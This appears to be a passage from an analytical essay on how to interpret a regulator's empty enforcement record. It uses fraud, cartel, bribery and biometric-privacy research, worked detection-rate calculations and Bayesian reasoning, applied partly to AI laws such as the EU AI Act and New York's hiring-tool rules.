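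Detecting a gradual decline in compliance requires several measurements taken in the same way. US hospitals' ratings of their own compliance fell before the first HIPAA settlement, which would fit weakening deterrence, but respondents mostly blamed budgets and managers. A gradual decline can also result from a compliance officer leaving and not being replaced. The decline points to deterrence more clearly if compliance recovers after the next enforcement case.

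The border test, which compares a company's behaviour where a rule is law with its behaviour elsewhere, can be used even when there has been no enforcement. A company that follows the rule worldwide probably has reasons other than the law, although it may just find one policy cheaper than several. A company that follows it only where the law applies is responding to the law, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it fears a penalty or just obeys laws.

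### Before the first case

Under a new law with no cases, an observer cannot check whether compliance jumps at the first case or fades after it. The nearest substitute is to check whether compliance changes when the regulator's powers do. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to publish training-data summaries for new models began a year before the Commission could fine developers for ignoring it. If the share of new models with a summary rose sharply when the Commission gained that power in August 2026, the prospect of penalties would be a likely reason. However, the Commission also sent its first information requests that month, so the effect of the new power would be hard to separate from the effect of the requests.

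Even a clear result would leave open the main question of what firms will do once they learn how the regulator behaves. Before the first case, they are reacting to a guess. Compliance may strengthen after a large fine that survives an appeal, or weaken after a small one that a court cancels. It could also weaken over two or three years without a case, with no event that an observer could date.

A lack of these signs doesn't rule out deterrence either. Nyborg and Telle point out that if penalties were harsh enough and firms made no mistakes, no firm would violate the law, so regulators would never impose a penalty. There would then be no jump or fading to observe.

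Measuring compliance now, while there are no cases, and keeping the dated results would let researchers compare the months before and after the first fine. For the AI Act, this could mean repeating the outside checks of training-data summaries and chatbot notices every few months. Without the earlier measurements, researchers could not tell even a large improvement after the fine from compliance that had been high all along.

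## Estimating violations that nobody detected

Outsiders can measure compliance when they can get the evidence, as with cookie banners, exhaust fumes and training-data summaries. But nobody can draw a random sample of bribes, and companies that fix prices hide the evidence. For offences like these, researchers use the detected violations to estimate how many went undetected.

To estimate undetected violations, researchers need more information than the number of detected ones. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that detection counts can be identical even when levels of misbehaviour differ greatly, because the intensity of monitoring can differ too. The additional information may be a burst of scrutiny that affected only some firms, a difference in skill between inspectors, an overlap between two lists of violators, or a change in the pattern of cases over the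 years.

### A sudden rise in scrutiny

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. In late 2001 an accounting scandal destroyed one of its clients, the energy company Enron, and then Andersen itself. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and investors also looked hard for further scandals.

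They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred these frauds.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions are true, the rate of exposed fraud among Andersen's former clients is the real rate of fraud. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud among other companies by this real rate gives the normal detection rate, which includes detection by anyone, such as auditors, lawyers or the regulator.

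Dyck and colleagues made the calculation for four kinds of misconduct. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios they report.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
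| Accounting cases announced by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

New auditors are likely to find false accounts but unlikely to discover some other violations, such as a client's secret price fixing. The assumption that everything came to light is therefore most plausible for the first two measures. Pooling those two gives a detection rate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

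The researchers estimated how common fraud was from the share of large companies that were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, which averaged 3.4% between 1998 and 2005. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large US public companies were committing fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

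The 10% estimate is too low if the scrutiny missed some frauds. If it exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate falls to about 0.27 and the share of companies committing fraud rises to about 13%. The estimate is too high if Andersen's clients committed fraud more often than other companies. If they did so one and a half times as often, the detection rate rises to about 0.5 and the share of companies committing fraud falls to about 7%.

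The evidence mostly supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. Before the collapse, they looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures. Between 2004 and 2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded, the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance. But some of the counts are tiny. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises the detection rate for auditor-exposed fraud from 0.29 to 0.59, while the rate for corrected accounts barely changes. The estimate based on 168 corrected accounts is therefore more reliable than the one based on 21 frauds.

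Among methods that compare detected cases, studying a group exposed to unusual scrutiny is the most useful when a law has no enforcement actions, because the scrutiny produces the cases. Suppose a leak reveals how 50 customers of one software supplier used its hiring tool, and 10 of them broke the law. The regulator has found no violators among 450 other employers. If those employers break the law as often, about 90 of them are violators and the regulator has missed them all. By the rule of three, its detection rate is probably below 3 in 90, or about 3%. The weak point is the assumption that the supplier's customers resemble other employers.

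### Differences between inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly inspects nuclear power plants, but its inspectors can miss violations. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that some violations came to light only through confidential tips or an inspector's chance appearance, and that nobody knew how many went undetected. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, had tried to find out, using data from more than 1,000 inspections to study how often plants broke the rules and how much inspectors varied in detecting violations.

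Comparing inspectors helps because the identity of the inspector should affect only what gets noticed. Suppose a regulator assigns two inspectors to similar plants at random. Over many visits, one reports a violation 40% of the time and the other 20%. The plants are alike, so the second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. How many both of them miss is still unknown:

| Share the better inspector catches | True violation rate | Share the other inspector catches |
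|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 100% | 20% |

All three rows would produce the same inspection reports. The comparison shows that one inspector is twice as likely as the other to detect a violation and that at least 40% of plants break the rules, but it can't show the actual violation rate. To find that rate, somebody has to measure what share of violations the better inspector detects.

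*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) discusses this problem for US tax audits. In one version of the model, the researcher can estimate only the product of the average evasion rate and the average detection rate. Other versions allow separate estimates, but only because of the mathematical form the researcher has chosen. Feinstein suggests giving a group of outstanding examiners a set of reference cases and using their results to calibrate everyone else's.

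The tax study used the audit programmes of 1982 and 1985, each with 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 of the returns in the sample. On average, an examiner detected about half of the undeclared income. Each dollar found therefore implied roughly two dollars of evasion, with a 90% confidence interval of about $1.60 to $2.40.

Using this model, Feinstein estimated that people who filed returns in 1982 underpaid their tax by $47 billion. The tax authority had estimated $46.2 billion, mainly by having examiners recheck returns with information that the first examiners lacked. Because the methods are so different, their close agreement is better evidence than either estimate alone. But the model also implied that examiners were slightly worse at spotting overstated deductions than hidden income, even though deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein saw this as a reason to be cautious about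 the absolute detection rates.

Inspectors' reports can differ for reasons other than skill. If a regulator sends its best inspectors to the worst plants, their high violation counts partly reflect the plants. An inspector who reads a rule too strictly will also look skilled, because the tax model assumes that examiners never report a violation that didn't happen. Familiarity matters too, since inspectors new to a Florida restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than those who had inspected it before (Jin and Lee, 2014, *A Tale of Repetition*).

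The second review of New York's bias audits was a small version of this comparison. If all the problems that the state auditors found were real, city staff had caught at most 6% of them, but nobody knows what the auditors missed. A regulator could learn more by assigning bias audits to its reviewers at random and recording what each one found, though there would be no differences to compare if none of them found anything.

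### Overlap between two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If 15% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 15% of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the number of violators.

Suppose complaints to a regulator identify 40 firms that broke a law, and a journalist working independently identifies 30. Six firms are on both lists. The journalist found 6 of the 40 firms that the complaints had identified, or 15%. If the journalist also found 15% of all violators, the 30 firms on the journalist's list are 15% of the total, so there are about 200 violators:

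40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two lists together name 64 different firms, because six appear twice. The public therefore knows of 64 of the 200 violators, or 32%.

The estimate depends heavily on the small number of firms that appear on both lists. With four firms in common it would be 300, and with nine it would be 133. If no firm appears on both lists, the formula gives no estimate, although the lack of overlap suggests that many violators remain unknown.

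The two lists must also be independent. If the journalist got some names from people who had already complained to the regulator, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. An overlap of 12 would cut the estimate to 100. The estimate will be too high if the two sources cover different industries, as when complaints come mainly from shops and the journalist studies banks. Both lists must also use the same definition of a violation and cover the same period.

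Some violators may be invisible to both sources. An employer that uses a hiring tool without telling anyone may prompt no complaint and leave nothing for a journalist to find. The estimate of 200 would then cover only violators that at least one source could have found, and the true number would be higher.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. He used a single list, of companies the European Commission had caught, and treated each year as a new round of sampling. The data covered 110 cases from 1984 to 2005 and involved 492 companies, 94 of which offended more than once.

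Each company has a history of the years in which the Commission did or did not catch it. For example, the Commission might have caught a company in 1990 and 1992 but not in 1991 or 1993. The model calculates how likely each history is, then finds the detection rates that make all the companies' histories together as likely as possible.

The model also needs the chance that a company is still "catchable" a year later. A company stops being catchable if it goes out of business, gives up cartels for good or learns to hide perfectly. Ormosi estimated that chance at 29% in the year after a capture and 88% in each later year. If the yearly detection rate is 15%, the likelihood of the history from 1990 to 1993 is

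0.29 × 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.15 × 0.96 ≈ 3%

The company stays catchable into 1991 but goes uncaught that year. It stays catchable into 1992, when the Commission catches it. The last factor is the chance that in 1993 it is no longer catchable or goes uncaught again.

The estimated detection rate was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi 2014), the published version, summarises the result as less than a fifth of cartelising firms being discovered. This is easy to misread, because the rate in the 2011 paper is yearly. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts eight years has a 73% chance of being caught at some point, and at 10% a year it has a 57% chance.

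The yearly rate is itself a maximum, because the model uses data only on companies that the Commission caught at least once, and companies that it never caught are probably harder to catch. Large companies raise the rate further, because each company's divisions appear in the data as one company, even though one division may take part in a cartel that another knows nothing about.

Detection rates also give little information about how much harm goes undetected, because cartels differ in size. Davies and Ormosi estimated that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

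A new law will have few repeat offenders, so in its early years comparing two independent lists of violators is more practical than estimating from repeat offences. The comparison requires lists that are kept separate from the start, with a record of how each name arrived. A regulator that merges complaints, press reports and its own findings into one file loses this information.

### The number and length of cases over time

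The pattern of cases after a policy change can reveal something about violations that nobody detected. Economists have studied this most closely for leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member that confesses.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) builds a model of cartels and tests it on every US cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years. If a leniency programme works, discoveries should jump at first as more cartels come to light, then fall below their old level as fewer cartels form.

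Suppose an economy has 100 cartels, the authorities catch 10% of them each year, and 10 new ones form each year. The authorities therefore record 10 cases a year. Now suppose a new programme doubles the detection rate to 20%.

| Cases in the year | 10 cartels still form each year | Only 6 form each year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 10 | 10 |
| Year 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 3 | 16 | 15 |
| Year 5 | 14 | 12 |
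| Year 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Long run | 10 | 6 |

The two columns are identical in the first year, and even by year 3 they differ by less than the usual year-to-year variation. In the right-hand column, where the programme deters cartels, the number of cases does not fall below its old level until year 7, and then only slightly. A budget cut might also cause a fall at that point, so the observer has to check that the authority's staffing and practices did not change.

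Miller's results were consistent with better detection and more deterrence. The 2011 version of Ormosi's paper describes the same study as finding no effect on deterrence, which contradicts Miller's summary.

Ormosi combined the number of cases with his estimated detection rates. If the authorities catch 10 cartels when the detection rate is 10%, about 100 exist. If they catch the same 10 when the rate is 20%, only about 50 exist. He concluded from this that deterrence improved sharply around 1996, when the European Commission introduced its first leniency programme.

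The duration of discovered cartels is another clue. Harrington and Chang reason that tougher enforcement first breaks up the least stable cartels, which tend to be short-lived, so the cartels that authorities discover next will on average have lasted longer. Suppose half of all cartels last two years and half last ten, and authorities discover both kinds equally often. The average discovered cartel has lasted six years. If a new policy makes the short-lived ones collapse, the average rises to ten. A rise in the average duration of discovered cartels may therefore be a sign that the policy is working.

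*Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) tested this theory on 126 cartels that the European Commission had discovered, using its 2002 leniency reform as the turning point. The theory predicts that the average length of discovered cartels rises soon after an effective reform and falls later, and the data fitted both predictions. Two earlier studies had found no support for the theory, and Zhou attributes this to their not properly separating short-run from long-run effects. But only five of the European cartels had formed after the reform, so the evidence for the later fall comes mainly from 40 cartels in US data.

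The end date of the data can produce a similar fall, whatever the policy. A cartel that formed in 2003 and appears in data ending in 2011 can't have lasted more than about eight years. Discovered cartels may also be unrepresentative of all cartels, and Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* calculates how large the resulting bias could be.

The two methods give different accounts of the same European policy. Zhou credits the 2002 reform with better detection and deterrence, while Ormosi found that it had no effect on detection, which had improved greatly in 1996. Either reform may have worked, but an argument that relies on one method to date the change is open to doubt.

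Counting confessions is no substitute for these methods. *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012) shows that a leniency programme can reduce the number of cartels without receiving a single application, because some cartels never form when companies fear that a partner will confess.

The same model shows that a programme can draw many applications and still increase the number of cartels. Each confession takes staff time away from finding cartels whose members keep quiet. Where penalties are low and confessions take as much work as other cases, the most stable cartels gain more from the reduced scrutiny than they lose from the threat of confession. The European Commission's cartel office had about 60 staff for some 50 cartels in the mid-2000s. The number of reports is also an unreliable measure of violations under any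 other law that asks companies to report their own, such as rules on AI incidents, because a good law and an ignored one can both produce no reports.

### Sorting later cases by the date of the conduct

An enforcement action usually specifies the years in which the conduct took place, so an observer can later count some of the violations that were under way in a year when the record showed few or none.

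The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans companies from bribing foreign officials. Before Congress passed it, more than 400 companies had admitted to the SEC that they had made questionable payments abroad. For about the next 25 years, the SEC and the Justice Department together brought only a handful of cases a year. They brought about five in 2004, nearly 40 in 2007 and more than 70 in 2010.

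Several of the largest cases involved conduct from the quiet years:

| Company | Years of the conduct | Case resolved |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, for bribes in Nigeria | About 1995 to 2004 | 2009 |
| Daimler | 1998 to 2008 | 2010 |
| Siemens | 2001 to 2007 | 2008 |

All three bribery schemes were under way in 2002. Anyone who took the small number of cases that year as a sign of honest business would have been wrong about three of the world's best-known companies. The later cases can't show how many other companies were paying bribes at the time.

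Later prosecutions reveal little about bribery in the 1980s. US prosecutors generally have five years to bring a criminal charge, and although a continuing conspiracy can extend that period, a case from 2008 will rarely reach back to 1985. The deadline therefore partly explains the lack of cases about bribes in the 1980s. The admissions of the 1970s make it hard to believe that bribery had stopped, but they predate the ban, which may have changed some companies' behaviour.

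The case count has also changed with policy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations and cases under the act for 180 days, so a drop in cases after that date is not evidence that companies paid fewer bribes.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has a similar history, except that most of its cases are private lawsuits. The 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The first notable suits came in 2015, against Facebook and the photo company Shutterfly. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million over face templates it had created starting in June 2011. One of the largest alleged violations had therefore gone on for almost four years before anyone sued.

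Suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law became much more common after the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. In a suit filed in December 2018, shortly before that ruling, a White Castle employee alleged that the company had required workers to scan their fingerprints since before the law existed and had not asked for her consent until 2018. If that is right, the violation began the day the law took effect and went unchallenged for ten years. The rise in suits does not show that companies' behaviour changed in 2019.

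Someone studying a young law can use these delays to correct recent counts. Suppose later cases show that 12 companies broke a law in its first year, but only three of those violations, or a quarter, had surfaced by the end of the second. If three violations from the fourth year have surfaced by the end of the fifth, the eventual total for the fourth year may also be about 12. Insurers use the same reasoning to estimate claims that customers have not yet made. The method assumes that violations keep surfacing at the same rate, which a court ruling like the one in Illinois can suddenly change. It also leaves out violations that are never discovered.

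### Borrowing a detection rate

When nobody has detected any violations, there are no differences between inspectors' reports, overlaps between lists or changes in case numbers to analyze. Sorting by date requires years of waiting. Unless a burst of scrutiny exposes some firms, the remaining option is to use a detection rate from a comparable law to estimate how many violators could exist without any of them entering the record.

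Suppose a law covers 1,000 firms, no enforcement actions are on record, and every case has had time to finish. The largest number of violators consistent with this, by the rule of three, is about 3 ÷ (detection rate × action rate). The table shows the result for detection rates from other fields.

| Borrowed detection rate | Where it comes from | Most violators if the regulator acts on half of detected violations | Most violators if it acts on 5% |
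|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Accounting cases announced by the SEC | 12 | 115 |
| 33% | Corporate fraud, pooled estimate | 18 | 182 |
| 20% | Cartel companies in the EU, in one year | 30 | 300 |
| 6% | Misstated accounts, another estimate | 100 | All 1,000 |

The 33% and the 6% both come from research on the accounts of US public companies. Dyck and colleagues take the lower figure from a study that used a model of chief executives' behaviour to infer hidden manipulation. The two estimates differ more than fivefold even though they cover the same country and much the same offence, so a rate borrowed from a different law is likely to be even less reliable. A borrowed rate can support only a rough limit, which is of no use if the regulator rarely acts on what it learns.

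Borrowing a detection rate from another field is most reasonable when the same kinds of people are in a position to notice the violation and have similar reasons to report it. Auditors, analysts and short sellers examine large companies' accounts, and specialist lawyers sue when a share price drops sharply. A job applicant rejected by an unlawful scoring tool has none of these people looking into the rejection. The 33% detection rate would therefore be a poor choice for a hiring law, where the rate is probably much lower.

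Detection rates under the same law can also differ between firms. Among companies with less than $750 million in assets, the estimated detection rate for securities-fraud lawsuits was 0.29, against 0.47 for larger ones. Dyck and colleagues explain that lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. A rate taken from cases against large technology companies is therefore likely to be too high for start-ups.

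Detection also depends on a law's age. US securities law was almost 70 years old when Enron collapsed, so investigators, lawyers and journalists knew what fraud looked like. Few people know what a violation of a new AI law looks like, and some who see one won't recognise it. A detection rate from an old law is usually best treated as a maximum for a new one, so the true number of violators could be well above the limit in the table.

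The detection rate also has to cover the same length of time as the law has been in force. The 20% for cartels is a yearly rate. At that rate, a violation that continued for three years would have about a 49% chance of being detected, so using 20% for a three-year-old law would understate the chance of detection. Using a three-year rate for a six-month-old law would overstate it.

The best source for a detection rate may be an earlier test of the same regulator. In New York, such a test found that the regulator detected about 6% of violations, and the rate is probably lower for employers that have published nothing. Even if the regulator detected 6% of violations and acted on half of those, the absence of enforcement actions would be consistent with 100 violators among 1,000 covered employers.

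A borrowed detection rate is unnecessary where outsiders can check compliance themselves, as they can with chatbot notices. It is more useful for hidden duties, such as a developer's handling of internal test results. For these, it is best to calculate the upper limit on the number of violators at both the highest and the lowest plausible rates. If the limit is in the hundreds even at the highest rate, the empty record is no evidence of compliance. If the limit is only a few even at the lowest rate, violations are probably rare, provided that the regulator has had the power and time to act.

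## Weighing the indicators together

Suppose a law has no enforcement actions, and an observer finds few complaints, no backlog and many closed files marked "no violation". The observer would find the same three things whether firms complied or many broke the law and nobody noticed, so the findings do little to show which happened. A finding is useful only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another.

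### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what an observer would usually find under each of the six explanations for an empty record, though real cases fit these patterns less neatly. The last column marks which indicators distinguish between the explanations and which findings several of them share.

| Indicator | Compliance for other reasons | Deterrence | Capacity limit | Undetected violations | Too little time | Informal resolution | Separates or shared? |
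|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers and time elapsed | Enough of both | Enough of both | Powers may be weak | Enough of both | Powers new or cases unfinished | Enough of both | Separates too little time from the rest |
| Complaints received | Few | Few | Many | Few | Any number | Many | Shared: "few" fits at least three |
| Results of test complaints | Arrive or get lost | Mostly arrive | Arrive or get lost | Often get lost | Arrive or get lost | Mostly arrive | Mostly shared |
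| Closures by reason | Mostly "no violation" | Mostly "no violation" | Few closures | Mostly "no violation" | Few closures yet | Many corrections | Separates informal resolution |
| Backlog | Small | Small | Large and ageing | Small | Recent cases only | Small | Separates a capacity limit |
| Yield of random inspections | Few violations | Few violations | Many | Many | Any number | Some, rarely repeated | Separates compliance from violations |
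| Outside measurement | Few violations | Few violations | Many | Many | Any number | Some, fewer after warnings | Separates compliance from violations |
| Reaction to a first case | Little change | Compliance rises, then fades | Little change unless more follow | Little change if firms still feel safe | No case yet | Little change | Separates deterrence |
| Conduct dates in later cases | Few in the empty years | Few in the empty years | Many | Many, if they surface | Several | Some | Separates, but years late |

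The entries for powers, complaints, closures and backlog are the same whether companies comply for other reasons or their violations go undetected, so even years of data on these four indicators would not show which explanation is right. They are also the easiest indicators for a regulator to compile from its own files, which may be why New York's department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance with the hiring law.

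Random inspections and outside measurement show whether violations are rare or just unpunished, as the scans of cookie banners did. If violations are common, the backlog and the closures help explain why the regulator punished nobody. If the backlog is small and there are few corrections, the regulator either doesn't know about these violations or has chosen not to act, and its response to simple cases would help show which.

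### A calculation with two findings

Bayes' rule is a way to combine findings. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the probability of the finding under that explanation, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Only the ratios between the probabilities of the finding matter, so doubling them all doesn't change the results.

An empty enforcement record could reflect high compliance, a capacity limit or undetected violations. Many firms break the law under the last two explanations. If all three start out equally likely, they remain about equally likely after the empty record is considered, because in the earlier example such a record was about as likely under each.

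The example now includes two findings like those in New York: test complaints get lost, and a second review finds far more problems than the regulator did. Nobody has measured how likely such findings are under each explanation, so the probabilities below are assumptions.

| Step | High compliance | Capacity limit | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assumed chance that test complaints get lost | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
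| Odds after the test complaints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The same as percentages | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Assumed chance that a second review finds far more problems | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Odds after both findings | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| The same as percentages | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Complaints may be lost even under high compliance, because a hotline that nobody needs can break without anyone noticing. Loss is more likely under a capacity limit, because a short-staffed agency may neglect its phone lines, and most likely under undetected violations, because something must be stopping the regulator from learning of them. A second reviewer should find little if firms comply, although a strict one may still find faults. If the agency is overloaded, a second reviewer may find problems that the agency missed by skimming its files.

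The next table changes the assumptions. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Changed assumption | High compliance | Capacity limit | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Test complaints get lost equally often under all three | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Reviewers are strict, so the chance of many problems under high compliance is 0.3 | 14% | 23% | 64% |
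| An overloaded regulator loses and misses as much as one that learns of few violations | 3% | 48% | 48% |
| The observer starts at 8 to 1 to 1 in favour of high compliance | 30% | 19% | 52% |
| Complaints get lost equally often, reviewers are strict, and the observer starts at 8 to 1 to 1 | 73% | 9% | 18% |

The probability of high compliance stays at 30% or below unless several assumptions favour it at once. The relative likelihood of a capacity limit and undetected violations is less stable, since changing only the assumptions about overloaded regulators can make them equally likely. The two findings are therefore better evidence that violations are common than of why the regulator took no action.

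The lost complaints probably deserve less weight than the main calculation gives them. A broken hotline makes the empty record less reassuring, but it doesn't make employers break the law. In the main calculation, the lost complaints raise the chance that violations are common from 67% to 80%, which makes sense only for someone who thought the chance was at least 80% before seeing the record. For most other observers, the second row of the table is a better guide.

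Random inspections would be much stronger evidence than either finding. If inspectors who catch every violation checked 60 covered firms at random and found none, the probability of high compliance would rise from 5% to nearly 100%, assuming that "common" violations means about one firm in five. If the inspectors caught only 6% of violations, as New York's reviewers may have done, the probability would rise only to about 10%.

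### Several explanations at once

The calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but a regulator can be short of staff and also unaware of most violations. Suppose the observer adds a fourth explanation, "both", with the same starting odds as the others and the same assumed probabilities as undetected violations. The results are 3% for high compliance, 15% for a capacity limit alone, 41% for undetected violations alone and 41% for both. The probability of undetected violations alone has fallen from 70% to 41% without any new evidence. The chance that the regulator misses most violations, with or without a staff shortage, is 82%.

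Estimating the violation, detection and action rates is sounder than choosing a single explanation for the absence of enforcement. Suppose a law covers 1,000 firms, 20% of them break it, the regulator detects 3% of the violations and acts on 10% of those, and every case has had time to finish. Of the 200 violators, the regulator detects six, and the expected number of enforcement actions is 0.6, so the chance of seeing none is about 55%. Detection and action are both weak here, so it is not useful to single out one as the explanation. The expected number of actions would rise to 6 if the detection rate were 30%, to 3 if the action rate were 50%, and to 30 with both changes.

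Each rate also has its own test, so two people who disagree about a law can see which number they disagree about.

An observer who cannot measure the rates can estimate a range for each. If the violation rate is between 5% and 40%, the detection rate between 1% and 6%, and the action rate between 5% and 50%, the expected number of actions is between 0.025 and 12. If there have been no actions, all three rates are very unlikely to be near the top of their ranges, but most other combinations remain possible.

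### What enforcement counts measure

The National Audit Office's *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016), a guide from the UK's public spending auditor, separates a regulator's inputs, such as staff, from its outputs, such as inspections and decisions, and its outcomes, such as better protection for consumers. Fines are outputs, though many people treat them as a regulator's purpose. The guide notes that regulators tend to report their activities, which gives relatively little information on whether they achieve the outcomes they want.

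Other indicators have weaknesses too. The National Audit Office gives the example of payment protection insurance, which British banks mis-sold on a huge scale. Complaints were an imperfect guide to how much mis-selling was happening at the time, because they might concern earlier sales. The Office recommends a "basket of indicators", partly because staff may change their behaviour in unintended ways once a measure becomes a target.

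In 2010 the audit office rated indicators for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, from 1 (more influenced by the regulator) to 3 (more influenced by other factors). The number of fines would presumably score 1, since the regulator decides how many to issue. Fines are therefore a reasonable measure of how active a regulator is, but a poor measure of how firms behave.

The UK's Pensions Regulator has reported performance indicators and outcome indicators separately. The performance indicators included how many training modules pension trustees passed, and the outcome indicators included the share of pensioners who depended on the compensation fund for failed schemes. An AI regulator could similarly publish its number of finished cases in one table and the share of chatbots that disclose they are AI in another.

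The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, goes further in its toolkit on inspections. It warns that judging inspectors by the number of violations or sanctions gives them an incentive to keep compliance low, so that they have more to count. A regulator judged by its fines would score zero if it achieved full compliance. The OECD recommends measuring public well-being instead, with improvements in compliance as a stand-in. It also advises against tying an inspectorate's funding to the violations it finds or the fines it imposes.

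### How the SEC's counts misled

After each fiscal year, the SEC, the US securities regulator, announces how many enforcement actions it brought, and it has used these figures in budget requests. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) reviewed 15 years of these actions and found that the SEC had counted many cases two or three times. For example, after winning a case against a broker, the SEC often opened a second proceeding to bar the broker from the industry, and it counted both. Over the period, these repeat proceedings rose from 23% to 34% of all actions.

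In 2008 the SEC celebrated a record 61 insider-trading cases. Seventeen of these were follow-on proceedings, nearly all against people whose original cases were already in the count. Without them the total was 44, below the 48 in 2002 and the 53 in 2003. In 2014 the SEC announced a record 755 enforcement actions of all kinds. According to Velikonja's figures, 254 of them were follow-on proceedings and 112 were against companies that had failed to file reports, which leaves 389.

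Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the agency disagreed with a number of the study's observations, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). But the SEC later changed its reporting to remove the double counting, according to OffshoreAlert's *SEC Performance Review*.

Observers can also count the same evidence twice. DLA Piper's article and Timko and Schmidt's describe the same state audit of New York's department. Someone who read both articles and updated on both of the audit's findings each time would put the probability of undetected violations at 88% instead of 70%.

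Another mistake is to treat cases that a regulator went looking for as a random sample. The SEC brought two actions in 2012 under a rule that restricts short selling before a public share offering, 23 in 2013 and 30 in 2014. The SEC had begun to pursue these cases vigorously, so the increase does not show that violations rose fifteenfold. Velikonja points out that it filed most of them in September, the last month of its fiscal year, and that they also boosted its annual total.

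A percentage can mislead in the same way if the agency chooses which cases to include. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, reported that it cooperated with prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of investigations. It had counted only the investigations that it referred to them.

People also tend to accept the reading that suits their view of a law or a regulator. In April 2026 the SEC (2026), under new leadership, accused its predecessors of misusing resources to "run up numbers". It reported 456 actions for the 2025 fiscal year. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, described this as the lowest total in at least 20 years. In November the SEC (2026) reported 348 actions for the 2026 fiscal year. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that enforcement actions and financial remedies "are not the only or most telling measures".

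Atkins's point is consistent with the National Audit Office's guidance, but it is also convenient for an agency whose numbers are falling, just as record totals were convenient for his predecessors. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) advises companies that the figures mean "lower numbers, not lower risk".

Even the size of the fall depends on which actions are counted. The total fell by 24%, but the 2025 figure included 84 actions against companies that had not filed reports, a category missing from the 2026 breakdown. Standalone actions fell by 22%, from 303 to 235, while follow-on proceedings rose by 64%, from 69 to 113. The monetary totals are harder to interpret. The SEC's headline figure for 2025 was $17.9 billion, but the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that it falls to about $2.7 billion without certain old judgments and amounts that defendants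 had already covered in related criminal cases. None of these figures shows whether fraud became more or less common.

One safeguard against bias is to write down the probabilities for each explanation before seeing the findings, ideally with someone who holds the opposite view of the law. Another is to ask whether the same evidence would lead to the same conclusion under a law one dislikes. Someone who takes a low number of complaints as a sign of evasion under a hiring law but of compliance under a tax law needs a reason for the difference, such as how easily victims can notice a violation.

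### What an AI regulator should publish from the first day

OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* advises policymakers to decide early what information they will need from firms, and reports that fewer than half of OECD members build benchmarks and indicators into their rules. The UK government's *Key Regulator KPIs* now collects the performance indicators of the country's most economically important regulators in one document. For an AI law, the most useful data would be:

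- the date each power took effect, for each set of rules, and the number of staff who can use it
- an estimate of how many firms or systems each rule covers, and how the regulator arrived at it
- complaints received under each rule, and the results of regular test complaints
- information requests, warning letters and other informal contacts
- closed cases by reason, separating cases outside the law, cases with no violation, corrections, and cases dropped for lack of staff
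- the share of each year's cases still open after one, two and three years
- the results of a small random inspection, separate from targeted inspections and including any that found nothing
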